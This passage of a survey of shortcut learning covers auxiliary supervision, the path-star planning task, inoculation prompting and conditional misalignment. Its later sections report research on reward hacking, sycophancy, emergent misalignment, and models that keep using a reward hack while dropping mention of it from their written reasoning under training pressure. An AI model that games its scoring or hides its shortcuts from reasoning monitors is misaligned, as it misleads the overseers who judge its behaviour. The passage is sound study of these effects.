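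Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted artificial cues in the training data and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reports gains when spurious features are strong. Its method, which trains on given reasons, did better than training without them on all three datasets, regardless of the amount of data. It also beat gradient regularisation, which limits how sensitive a model's output is to chosen parts of the input.

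Planted cues may explain part of the difference from Ross and colleagues' results. A planted cue is unrelated to the meaning of the example, so a good explanation would not mention it. Natural cues such as negation and word overlap often appear in legitimate explanations, so learning to write those explanations does not necessarily reduce a model's reliance on the cues.

### Explanation content or mere regularisation

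Any extra target could reduce overfitting just by giving the model another task to learn. To test this with shuffled explanation data, Stacey and colleagues moved the attention targets to random words within each sentence, and Ross and colleagues paired each example with another example's explanation. The table gives the change from training without explanations. Ross and colleagues' figures are for the largest BART model trained on 1,000 examples.

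| Auxiliary target | SNLI (points) | SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the marked words | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Attention to shuffled words | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct explanations | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Shuffled explanations | −0.6 | −1.8 |

In both studies, the real data helped and the shuffled data hurt performance, so regularisation alone cannot explain the gains. The one exception was HANS, where shuffled explanations seemed to help slightly more than correct ones (0.9 points against 0.4), but the margins of error overlap. All the scores there were close to 50%, so no version had learned to handle word overlap.

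Shuffling, as a control, trains a model on wrong information, so it does not rule out that a much cruder target would work as well as the marked words. For example, nouns make up 46% of the words that workers marked, and attention supervision raised nouns' share of BERT's attention from 28% to 44%. None of these studies tested a target that simply favoured nouns or gave half the attention to the premise.

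Ross and colleagues also compared kinds of explanation. Explaining why the right answer was correct, such as why "pet store" answers a question about where to get a dog, raised accuracy on questions with misleading cues by 2.2 points from a base of 49.0%. Explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and doing both lowered it by 1.7 points. The last two kinds of explanation are longer, but shortening them did not make them helpful. Ross and colleagues suspect that an explanation works better when it stays close to the topic of the right answer.

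### Labels for the shortcut

When a designer knows what the shortcut is, the auxiliary information can be the shortcut's value in each example. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses these values only in training. The method assumes that the shortcut and the label are correlated but neither causes the other, as with the background of a photograph and the bird in it.

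The method first reweights the examples to remove the correlation:

weight = P(label) × P(shortcut value) / P(this label and shortcut value together)

Suppose there are 100 pictures, half of water birds and half of land birds, and the background matches the bird in 90. Each matching combination has 45 pictures, so each picture in it gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5/0.45 ≈ 0.56. Each mismatched combination has 5 pictures, which each get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5/0.05 = 5. All four combinations then have a total weight of 25, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

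In the reweighted data, a representation that contains only the core feature must have the same distribution for both backgrounds. Any difference between the two groups must come from the shortcut, so the method penalises it:

joint loss = weighted task loss + λ × (distance between the two groups' representations)²

The squared distance is the average similarity between pairs of representations within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between members of different groups. It is zero when the groups have the same distribution.

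The penalty also needs the weights. Suppose the representation consists of a perfect core feature, equal to +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds. Without weights, its average is (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8 for pictures with water and −0.8 for those with land, so the penalty would penalise the model for recognising the bird. With weights, both averages are 0. A representation of the background alone would average +1 and −1 with or without weights, and would incur the full penalty.

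The penalty reduces the instability that a few heavily weighted counterexamples cause when data is limited. With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough. Makar and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the penalty limits the total weight on the direction separating the two groups to τ/D, where τ is the largest distance the penalty allows and D is the distance between the groups' average inputs. A more conspicuous shortcut has a larger D and thus a tighter limit, which counteracts the advantage that a large scale gave the shortcut in the two-feature example.

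One of their tests was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Test data with the same correlation | Test data without it |
|---|---|---|
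| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best when the correlation disappeared and lost almost no performance when it remained. On bird pictures, the penalty helped even when the training data had no correlation. Makar and colleagues also had to change how they chose among trained models, because a model can satisfy the penalty on its training data but not on new data. They first rejected any model whose two groups still differed significantly on validation data.

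All these tests used images. Matton and colleagues apply the same causal assumptions to text, for example to predict an occupation from a biography without relying on the person's gender. But they edit the biography at test time instead of penalising the representation, so they do not test Makar and colleagues' penalty.

The penalty should work better for shortcuts such as gender or a film director's name than for word overlap, which a model still needs to judge entailment. Forcing the model to represent high-overlap and low-overlap pairs alike could remove some of the information about overlap. In its basic form, the method handles only one shortcut with two values, though Makar and colleagues suggest extensions for more values.

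### Costs and shortcuts of the auxiliary target

The targets differ greatly in cost. Related tasks and hidden words need no new annotation. A short program can often label a known text shortcut, such as negation, in every example. Explanations need human annotators, and e-SNLI has them for about 550,000 training pairs. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that a thousand explanations may help more than a hundred thousand. But they compared models trained on the same number of labelled examples, so it is unclear whether the money for explanations would be better spent on more labels or counterexamples.

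An auxiliary target can have a shortcut, just as the task itself can. A model can meet much of the attention target by giving nouns more weight than punctuation, without learning which nouns matter. Explanations have standard phrasings, such as "Just because it is a person does not mean it is a child", and a model that has already predicted "neutral" could fill in that pattern with a word from each sentence. A low auxiliary loss therefore does not prove that the model has learned the core feature.

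### Consistency training

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the target, so it needs no annotation. In one version, the model answers a plain prompt and then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion. Another version matches internal activations instead of answers. Both are meant to penalise any influence of the cue, but neither checks that the original answer was right.

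In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on models they had trained to misbehave. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault for the two methods just described, with 20 runs per result.

| Fault | Matching answers (points) | Matching activations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
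| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | +10.0 | +18.8 |
| Using a false cue in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |

The third fault is itself a shortcut. In its training data, users proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked for confirmation, and they were always right, so a model could fit every example by agreeing with the user. Consistency training made the models agree with wrong answers more often, although the increase was statistically significant only when the training matched activations. The models' answers to plain prompts often already contained the fault, so training on those answers reinforced it. Africa and Mani note that the same methods strengthened good behaviour in earlier studies, which started from ordinary models whose answers to plain prompts were usually sound.

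The results for restaurant reviews are closer to the word-level shortcuts in classifiers. Mentions of ambience correlated with ratings of 3 or 4 in training, and Africa and Mani reversed that correlation in the test. Neither change in the table is statistically significant, and across the five other methods, half the runs improved and half got worse. The evidence therefore supports entrenchment only for faults that stay the same when the prompt changes.

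The same condition applies to any shortcut. If a model relies on word overlap and the altered input keeps the overlap, the model will probably give the same wrong answer to both versions. The consistency loss is then close to zero, so training on it does little to correct the error.

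## Auxiliary supervision for models that generate text

A text generator can be trained with a target for every token it writes, while a classifier has one target per input. Under teacher forcing, however, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, which can make later tokens so easy to predict that the model learns almost nothing about the intended task from them.

### The path-star task

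A path-star graph consists of a start node with several arms of equal length. The model receives the start node, a target node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's edges. It must write the path from the start to the target.

In an example from Frydenlund, 12 arms leave node 29, and each has five nodes, counting node 29 itself. The target is node 2, and the answer is the path "29 12 6 59 2", which uses four of the graph's 12 × 4 = 48 edges. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from one example to the next.

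| Token to predict | Correct tokens the model already has | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | None | Copy the start node from the question |
| 12 | 29 | Trace the arm back from node 2 |
| 6 | 29 12 | Find the edge that starts at 12 |
| 59 | 29 12 6 | Find the edge that starts at 6 |
| 2 | 29 12 6 59 | Copy the target node from the question |

Only predicting node 12 requires a search. Twelve edges start at node 29, and the model can choose the right one only by working back from node 2 to 59, then 6, then 12. A model that learns everything except this search still predicts four of the five tokens correctly in training. When it has to write the whole path itself, it picks one of the 12 edges at random, so it gets the path right about 8% of the time.

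Researchers call the single-edge look-up the *Clever Hans cheat*, after the horse that relied on its questioner's movements. Here the derivative task is to continue a path whose earlier nodes are correct. The look-up solves that task perfectly but cannot find the first node of the arm.

### The case against next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to show that teacher forcing itself can cause a failure to plan. They argue that a model trained this way may never learn to predict the next token well. The more familiar criticism of text generators, that their errors accumulate, assumes that the model has learned to do this and goes wrong only when it builds on its own output. If such a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

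Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model learns the look-up early because it is simple, that the tokens the look-up predicts then produce almost no gradient, and that the one remaining token is too hard to learn by itself. Suppose the model could perform any of ten operations at each of the three steps back from node 2 to node 12. With a separate target for each step, it would have to try at most 30 operations. With a target only for the final result, partly correct solutions earn no credit, so it would have to try up to 10³ = 1,000 combinations. They prove that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, under simplifying assumptions about how the model searches.

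They tested the argument on a small Transformer trained from scratch, a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape until it fitted them all. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were about as accurate as choosing an arm at random. They must therefore have memorised the first node of each training path.

To check for the look-up, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct first node with a randomly chosen one. The models almost always followed the arm that began with that node, regardless of where it led. The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were difficult to train on at all.

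Two changes to the training made the task at least partly learnable. The first reversed the answer to "2 59 6 12 29". Finding each node after the first then takes a single look-up, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The second, called *teacherless* training, replaces every correct earlier token with the same dummy token, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. Most models could not fit even the training data this way, but on some of the easier graphs, models fit it and also solved new examples. These models learned the later nodes first, which suggests they worked backwards from the target.

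An earlier paper by Frydenlund, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also says that teacherless training succeeds inconsistently, but accepts its successes as evidence against teacher forcing. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports more reliable results from training a model to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same problem affects richer tasks, such as writing stories. A novel may open with a conflict, reveal the backstory later and then use it to resolve the conflict. Its author has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained by teacher forcing is given both the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan.

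### Supervision adulteration

Frydenlund accepts that models learn the look-up but disputes that next-token training is the cause. He calls the supervision *adulterated* because it includes so much information that most of the targets teach the look-up. In his view, training has to break the search into smaller subtasks that the model can learn on the way to the full search, but it does not have to prevent the look-up.

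His experiments used very small models with eight layers, on graphs with two to five arms of 5 to 15 nodes. He trained each model on 100 million freshly generated examples, so it could not succeed by memorising them. He counted a run as a success if the model wrote more than 95% of the test paths correctly. All 40 runs with ordinary training failed, even those on graphs with only nine nodes.

Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the edges. These models read from left to right, so what they compute at one edge cannot use later edges. They need one procedure for when 12→6 comes before 6→59 and another for when it comes after. When Frydenlund listed each arm's edges in order, with the arms still mixed together, all the runs on two to four arms of five nodes succeeded. He went back to random order to test his other remedies.

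The table gives the number of successful runs out of five.

| Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 7 nodes | 5 arms of 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Some earlier tokens hidden at random | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicting the set of future nodes | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking the future nodes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scratchpad with the path's nodes in any order | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
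| Scratchpad with the path's nodes in numerical order | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Training on trees | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Varying the target node | 5 | 2 | 2 | Not tested |

Each result comes from only five runs, so a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence. Some unsuccessful runs were also performing well above chance when training ended and might have succeeded if trained longer.

### Hiding earlier tokens

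The first remedy is to hide some of the correct earlier tokens during training. If node 12 is hidden when the model has to predict node 6, the model can't use the easy method of looking up the edge from 12, but it can still work back from 2 to 59 and from 59 to 6. Predicting node 12 is harder because it takes the same two steps and one more, so predicting node 6 this way is practice for predicting node 12.

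Predicting some hidden tokens gives the model practice that is less similar to the task. If the model can see 12 but not 6, it can predict 59 by moving forward along two edges. Frydenlund is unsure how much this helps with a search that has to run backwards.

He also tried replacing the correct tokens with random nodes, so that a look-up would often give the wrong answer. This worked about as well as hiding them. Combining hidden tokens with ordered edges worked better than either change alone. On graphs with five arms of nine nodes, the combination succeeded in three of five runs, while hiding the same kind of spans without ordering the edges never succeeded.

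### Predicting several future tokens

A model can also learn to predict more than the next token. In the simplest version, it must identify all the remaining nodes of the path at every step. After writing 29, it has to find 12, 6, 59 and 2 without having seen any of them in the answer. Nodes 59, 6 and 12 are one, two and three steps back from the target, node 2, so each is harder to find than the last.

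Frydenlund's best method also uses the order of the nodes. The model gives each node a score, and an auxiliary loss trains it to score nearer nodes on the path above later ones:

ranking loss at one step = sum of max(0, 1 − (score of the nearer node − score of the later node)) over all pairs of remaining path nodes

Suppose the model has written 29 and gives nodes 12, 6, 59 and 2 the scores 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. The order is right, but 12 and 6 are only 0.5 apart, so that pair adds 0.5 to the loss. All the other pairs are at least 1 apart and add nothing.

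A second sum applies the same formula to every pair made up of one node on the path and one off it. If node 46, the first node of a wrong arm, also has a score of 2, its pairs with nodes 12, 6, 59 and 2 add 1, 1.5, 3 and 4, for a total of 9.5. Frydenlund found the second sum crucial. A model that has learned only the look-up gives the first nodes of all the arms equal scores, and the second sum trains it to give them different ones.

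The model learns these scores alongside the ordinary next-token targets and does not need them after training. Ranking succeeded in all five runs on graphs with three arms of 12 nodes and in three of five runs on graphs with two arms of 15. None of the five runs succeeded on graphs with five arms of 12, though all did better than chance. Giving nearer nodes larger fixed weights in the loss worked less well, perhaps because the distant nodes then had too little influence.

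The ordinary next-token targets still reward the look-up, and models trained by ranking still learn it. That they succeed anyway is good evidence for Frydenlund's claim that a remedy does not have to prevent the look-up.

In large language models, multi-token prediction usually takes a different form. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes several output layers that share one internal representation and each predict a different future token. One purpose of this method is to generate text faster, so its use alone does not show that developers consider it a remedy for shortcuts.

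### Scratchpads

A *scratchpad* is intermediate text that a model learns to write before its answer. The model can use this text to work out the answer, which isn't possible with the explanations that some classifiers learn to write after their labels.

One obvious scratchpad for the path-star task is the path written in reverse. The model can write "2 59 6 12 29" one look-up at a time and then reverse it, and this worked in every run. Frydenlund thinks this solves the task for the wrong reasons, because the designer has supplied the procedure and the model has not learned to search. But reverse look-up gives the right answer on every path-star graph, so it is not strictly a shortcut. It counts as a remedy if the goal is correct paths, but not if the goal is a model that can discover the procedure for itself.

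To study that second goal, Frydenlund trained models to write the path's nodes in any order. None chose reverse order, which would have made the task easy. The scratchpad still helped on small graphs, because the model has to trace several edges whenever two consecutive nodes in the scratchpad are not neighbours on the arm. Writing the nodes in numerical order helped for the same reason.

The most informative result is the failure of a version in which the model had to list the first and last nodes of every arm in pairs, such as 12 and 2 for the arm in the example. Frydenlund tried four arrangements, with either node first and the pairs sorted by either node. He ran each arrangement five times for each graph size, from two to five arms. Only 4 of the 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms.

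The models learned part of the scratchpad. They could find all the first nodes, which share an edge with the start, and all the last nodes, which appear in only one edge. They could sort whichever set determined the order, but they could not match the first nodes to the last nodes. On graphs with four arms, they matched the first, second and third pairs correctly about 25%, 33% and 50% of the time, as they would by guessing among the remaining nodes. When Frydenlund supplied the correct pairs, the models wrote the correct path every time.

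Matching a given first node with its last node involves no choice, since the model only has to follow the arm. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in connecting distant nodes, not in planning. The failure also shows that more intermediate text does not always help. This scratchpad added targets, but the model had to connect the two ends of an arm without any targets for the steps in between.

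### Training on trees

Another remedy is to change the graphs. In Frydenlund's *split trees*, an arm can split into side branches on its way to the target, and the model must write out each side branch before it continues along the main path.

For example, suppose node 12 leads to both 6 and 70, and 70 is a dead end. The correct output is "29 12 70 6 59 2". No edge connects 70 to 6, so the model cannot predict 6 by looking up an edge from 70. It also has to put 70 before 6, which requires identifying which one leads to the target. Each split is therefore a small path-star task with two arms.

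Models trained mostly on such trees, with path-star graphs making up 10% of the examples, learned to solve small path-star graphs. Training only on path-star graphs had failed, even though those examples matched the test exactly.

A version in which an arm could split into more branches succeeded less often. Several orders were then correct, so the training target divided the probability equally among the possible next nodes. Frydenlund suspects that this taught the models to spread their guesses evenly over the branches, as models that fail the original task already do.

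### Varying the target

In the original task, the target is always at the end of an arm. Frydenlund also trained models on questions whose target could be any node after the start, while still requiring the whole arm as the answer. On an arm with nodes 12, 6, 59 and 2, in that order, finding node 12 takes one step back if the target is 6, two if it is 59 and three if it is 2. The model can learn the short searches first, although the test includes only the longest.

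This remedy leaves all the look-ups in place, since the model still receives the correct earlier tokens and the same edges. It succeeded in 16 of 20 runs on arms of five nodes. Training on arms of different lengths provides similar practice, and succeeded in all 20 runs with arms of two to five nodes but in only 4 of 20 with arms of up to seven.

Whether varying the target worked depended on the set-up. Hu and colleagues had tried the same change without success. When Frydenlund returned to a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible node labels and a question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn the task.

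### Subtasks and scale

Ordinary teacher forcing also fails on the original task in Frydenlund's experiments, which is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's narrower finding. Their broader suggestion, that next-token training is inadequate for planning, is harder to defend because small changes to the examples make the task learnable. Frydenlund argues that natural text seldom has the structure that makes the original task hard to learn, but he did not test this.

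His own explanation is also too strong in one respect. He says that breaking the task into subtasks is necessary, but the evidence only supports the claim that it helps a great deal. Listing the edges in order was enough for small graphs, and it added no subtasks. He acknowledges that it is hard to define exactly what counts as a subtask, which makes it easy to find one in any method that works.

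Frydenlund's methods all stopped working as the graphs grew, and even ranking, the best of them, failed on graphs of 56 nodes. He reports that Saparov and colleagues saw similar limits on more varied graphs, and that a scratchpad recording a systematic search did not remove them. The remedies show that small models can learn to search small graphs, but not that the same training would produce a general ability to search.

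Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found an exception when the model memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt. They trained a model on two kinds of example from a single very large path-star graph. In one kind, the model was given a node and had to name a neighbour; these examples covered every edge in both directions. In the other, it was given the last node of an arm and had to produce the whole path. The model then found the paths to last nodes that were not included in the path examples, although it had no separate targets for the steps back to the first node.

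The exponential argument would rule this out only if the model had to combine a series of separate look-ups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of the nodes reflected their distances in the graph, even for nodes that never appeared together in training. Choosing the right arm then takes something closer to a single comparison. The researchers do not fully explain why training produces these representations, and the representations would not help if every prompt contained a new graph.

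### Predicting latent states

A later method adds a target inside the model. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small extra network to predict how the main model's internal state will change. The network receives the state after one token and the correct next token, and it must predict the state after that token. The training loss has three parts:

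total loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × state error + λ₂ × output mismatch

The state error measures how far the predicted state is from the actual one. The output mismatch measures how much the next-token probabilities calculated from the two states differ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these terms. Training treats the actual state as a fixed target, because the model could otherwise reduce the error by making all its states alike.

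The extra network has no access to the prompt, so the model's state after reading 29 must contain enough information for the network to determine what follows 12, then what follows 6, and so on. An ordinary Transformer can leave that information in the prompt and retrieve it when needed. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both tokens and states perfectly, each state must contain everything from the earlier text that is relevant to predicting the rest.

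The method solved close to 100% of new examples on each of the three types of graph tested: two arms of 10 nodes, five arms of 5, and seven arms of 7. A rival method, the Belief State Transformer, solved the first two types but began to fail on the third.

These results are not directly comparable with Frydenlund's, because Teoh and colleagues used 200,000 fixed training graphs and 100 possible labels, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had, while Frydenlund used fresh graphs and fewer labels. Earlier tests of the rival methods also used fresh graphs, with 50 labels. The latent method succeeded in the harder setting of fixed graphs and more labels, but Teoh and colleagues had it predict far enough ahead to reach the target from the start node. They also did not test graphs much larger than Frydenlund's.

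The method helped on another task that rewards planning. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

| Training | Accuracy on Countdown |
|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.1% |
| Several future tokens, one step further ahead | 39.2% |
| Several future tokens, eight steps further ahead | 57.3% |
| Latent states, one step ahead | 54.8% |
| Latent states, eight steps ahead | 58.7% |

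Most of the models' arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where a model that had planned badly would write a false result to reach the target. Predicting latent states reduced these errors, but predicting several tokens worked almost as well when the horizon was long enough.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Predicting latent states two steps ahead raised average accuracy on eight language tests from 58.8% to 59.2% but made next-token prediction slightly worse. Either ordinary text seldom causes the path-star problem or these tests seldom reveal it.

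### Supervised reasoning steps

Large models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so training can supervise the steps as well as the result. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical arguments by Malach and by Wies and colleagues that some tasks with many steps become learnable by next-token training when the training text includes each step before the answer. The failure on the path-star task is consistent with this, because the useful steps there are the reversed path, which the original training text does not include before node 12.

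Frydenlund's scratchpad results support the same conclusion on a small scale. Supplying every step back from the target worked in all the runs, while asking for the two ends of each arm almost always failed. The scratchpads also affected the answers. Models that wrote a wrong scratchpad then wrote a wrong path, but they often wrote the right path when given a correct scratchpad. Showing that a model uses its intermediate steps requires this kind of evidence, because a model could in principle write good steps and find the answer another way.

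The evidence is weaker for large models. Frydenlund cites a finding by Sprague and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and other symbolic tasks, but that finding concerns the benefit of writing steps, not of training on correct ones. The theory and the small experiments give a good reason to supply correct steps when they are known, but do not establish how much a current model would gain.

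### Penalties on written reasoning

Supervision can also penalise reasoning the designers do not want. Like the loss-based remedies for classifiers, this penalty does not show the model how to solve the task.

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it measured were cases of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

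| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in open discussion of shortcuts, not in their use. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the training by the words in the reasoning would then have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

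In a comparison run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the amount of discussion about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the fall. The original run was small, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

When training penalizes a model for reasoning about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it in its reasoning. The second option is itself a shortcut, because the model keeps the reward that the original shortcut earns. An inoculation prompt explicitly asks for the shortcut during training, so it at least doesn't create this incentive to hide it.

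## Adding information to the input

Input augmentation can add notes about the core feature, such as a record of who paid whom, which can make that feature easier to use. It can also add notes about the shortcut, such as an inoculation prompt. These can account for the pattern in the training labels, making the model less likely to adopt the shortcut as its default. Most of these methods add the information only during training, so the model must work without it afterwards.

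### Marking who did what

A *predicate-argument structure* lists a verb with whoever performs the action and whatever the action affects. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, used an automatic tool to find these structures and appended up to three of them to each training sentence. For example, "Someone takes the drink, then holds it" gained two:

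| Verb | Who acts | What the action affects |
|---|---|---|
| takes | Someone | the drink |
| holds | Someone | it |

The added words follow the sentence in the input, with markers to show where each verb and role begins. They would list the actor as payer for both "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor", but the doctor as payer for "The doctor paid the actor". The test sentences had no added words, so any gain has to come from a change in how the model processes ordinary text.

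Moosavi and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with and without the structures, and compared the results with those from a product of experts that targeted word overlap. Each score is the average of five runs.

| Test set | BERT | BERT with structures | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.2% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| MultiNLI pairs that the hypothesis alone does not give away | 75.3% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
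| HANS, lexical overlap | 62.9% | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 52.1% | 53.5% | 68.1% |
| HANS, constituent | 56.0% | 58.3% | 68.8% |
| "And false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 55.5% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| "And true is true" added to the hypothesis | 59.5% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| "And true is true" added five times to the premise | 81.3% | 81.5% | 80.7% |

BERT improved on every test, but usually by a point or less. The one large gain was on the part of HANS that includes swapped subjects and objects, where the structures should help most, but scores on that part varied by about as much from run to run. Product of experts did far better on the other two parts of HANS but worse on several tests it did not target. RoBERTa gained nothing from the structures on any of the eight tests, as with joint training on HANS.

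### A shortcut that the task data do not reward

The structures helped much more on SWAG, a commonsense test where the model reads a description of a scene and chooses the most plausible of four endings. A model given only measures of word overlap scores 65% on MultiNLI but 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing. Training on SWAG therefore doesn't reward choosing the ending that shares the most words with the description.

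Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong ending in each test question with a near copy of the description. They made the copies by swapping the subject and object, replacing the first verb with its opposite, or replacing a name.

| New wrong ending | BERT | BERT with structures | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test) | 81.1% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Subject and object swapped | 27.7% | 47.1% | 49.1% | 60.9% |
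| Verb replaced with its opposite | 18.3% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 47.7% |
| Name replaced | 7.9% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 38.6% |

BERT usually chose the near copy. The swapped endings are the best evidence of a shortcut because they are often nonsense, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key". Endings with the opposite verb are weaker evidence because they can be reasonable. For example, someone who is sitting may then stand up. The test with replaced names has only 190 questions.

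A likely explanation is that SWAG's ordinary wrong endings seldom repeat the description, so fine-tuning doesn't discourage a preference for repetition that the model brings from pre-training. An audit of SWAG would not reveal this shortcut. Reweighting would not help either, because a bias-only model that performs at chance cannot identify examples to discount. Adding the structures doesn't require finding such examples, and it helped all three models that Moosavi and colleagues tested, although BERT still chose the right ending less than half the time. Scores on the ordinary test fell by about two points.

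### Inoculation prompting

A designer who knows the shortcut can describe it in the training prompt. In its main shortcut experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each input included the review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambience. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience were always rated 3 or 4, and all the others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly.

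Wichers and colleagues added an instruction to every training input, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", and left it out at test time. The model did much better on the reversed test than one trained without the instruction. The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Telling a normally trained model at test time that ratings did not depend on the category made little difference.

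Every review in the training data that mentioned ambience had a high rating, so methods that give counterexamples more weight would have had none to use. The extra information came from the designer, who knew which correlation was spurious and could describe it in a sentence.

### Why asking for the shortcut can prevent it

Wichers and colleagues suggest that training changes a model only as far as its behaviour differs from what the labels reward. If the prompt already makes the model favour reviews that mention ambience, training has less reason to build that preference into the model's default behaviour. They express this as

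change in default behaviour = k × (strength that training rewards − strength that the prompt already produces)

Here k is the fraction of a change learned with the prompt that remains without it. Suppose the labels give a bonus of 2 points for mentioning ambience, and the untrained model gives no bonus without a prompt. Ordinary training has to add the full 2 points. If an inoculation prompt produces a bonus of 1.5 points, training adds only 0.5, and with k = 0.8 the default bonus rises by 0.4. If the prompt produced a bonus of 2.5 points, training would push the default bonus slightly below zero.

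The formula applies to wanted behaviour too, so a good prompt should produce the shortcut but not the skill the designer wants to teach. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues trained for playfulness while inoculating against brevity, and the model became almost as playful as with ordinary training but hardly any briefer. When they trained for empathy while inoculating against playfulness, the model learned neither. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the playfulness prompt left little empathy to learn.

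If the formula is right, a designer can compare prompts before training by measuring how strongly each one brings out the shortcut. For the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues measured the gap between the untrained model's performance on data with the training correlation and on data with that correlation reversed. The gap correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training with the same prompt. That figure is based on only a handful of prompts, some of them neutral or irrelevant, so it partly reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. In three other settings, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. The check failed for one model that had no training in following instructions, because none of the prompts brought out the unwanted behaviour beforehand.

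Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts can't alone explain the result. Among prompts that named ambiance, describing the correlation worked better than telling the model to give such reviews a higher rating. Mentioning the category explicitly also worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance".

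Small changes in wording mattered even more in an experiment on models agreeing with users, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts that asked the model to praise the user made it praise users less but did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. An inoculation prompt may therefore suppress only the part of a behaviour that it describes. A designer also has to know about the shortcut in advance to write such a prompt.

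### Conditional misalignment

In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues also put an inoculation prompt back at test time. The inoculated model then relied on ambience more than a model trained without the prompt did, so inoculation had made the shortcut depend on the prompt rather than removing it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this problem in models with broader faults. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Inoculation can make the misbehaviour disappear on standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it may return when a prompt resembles the training context.

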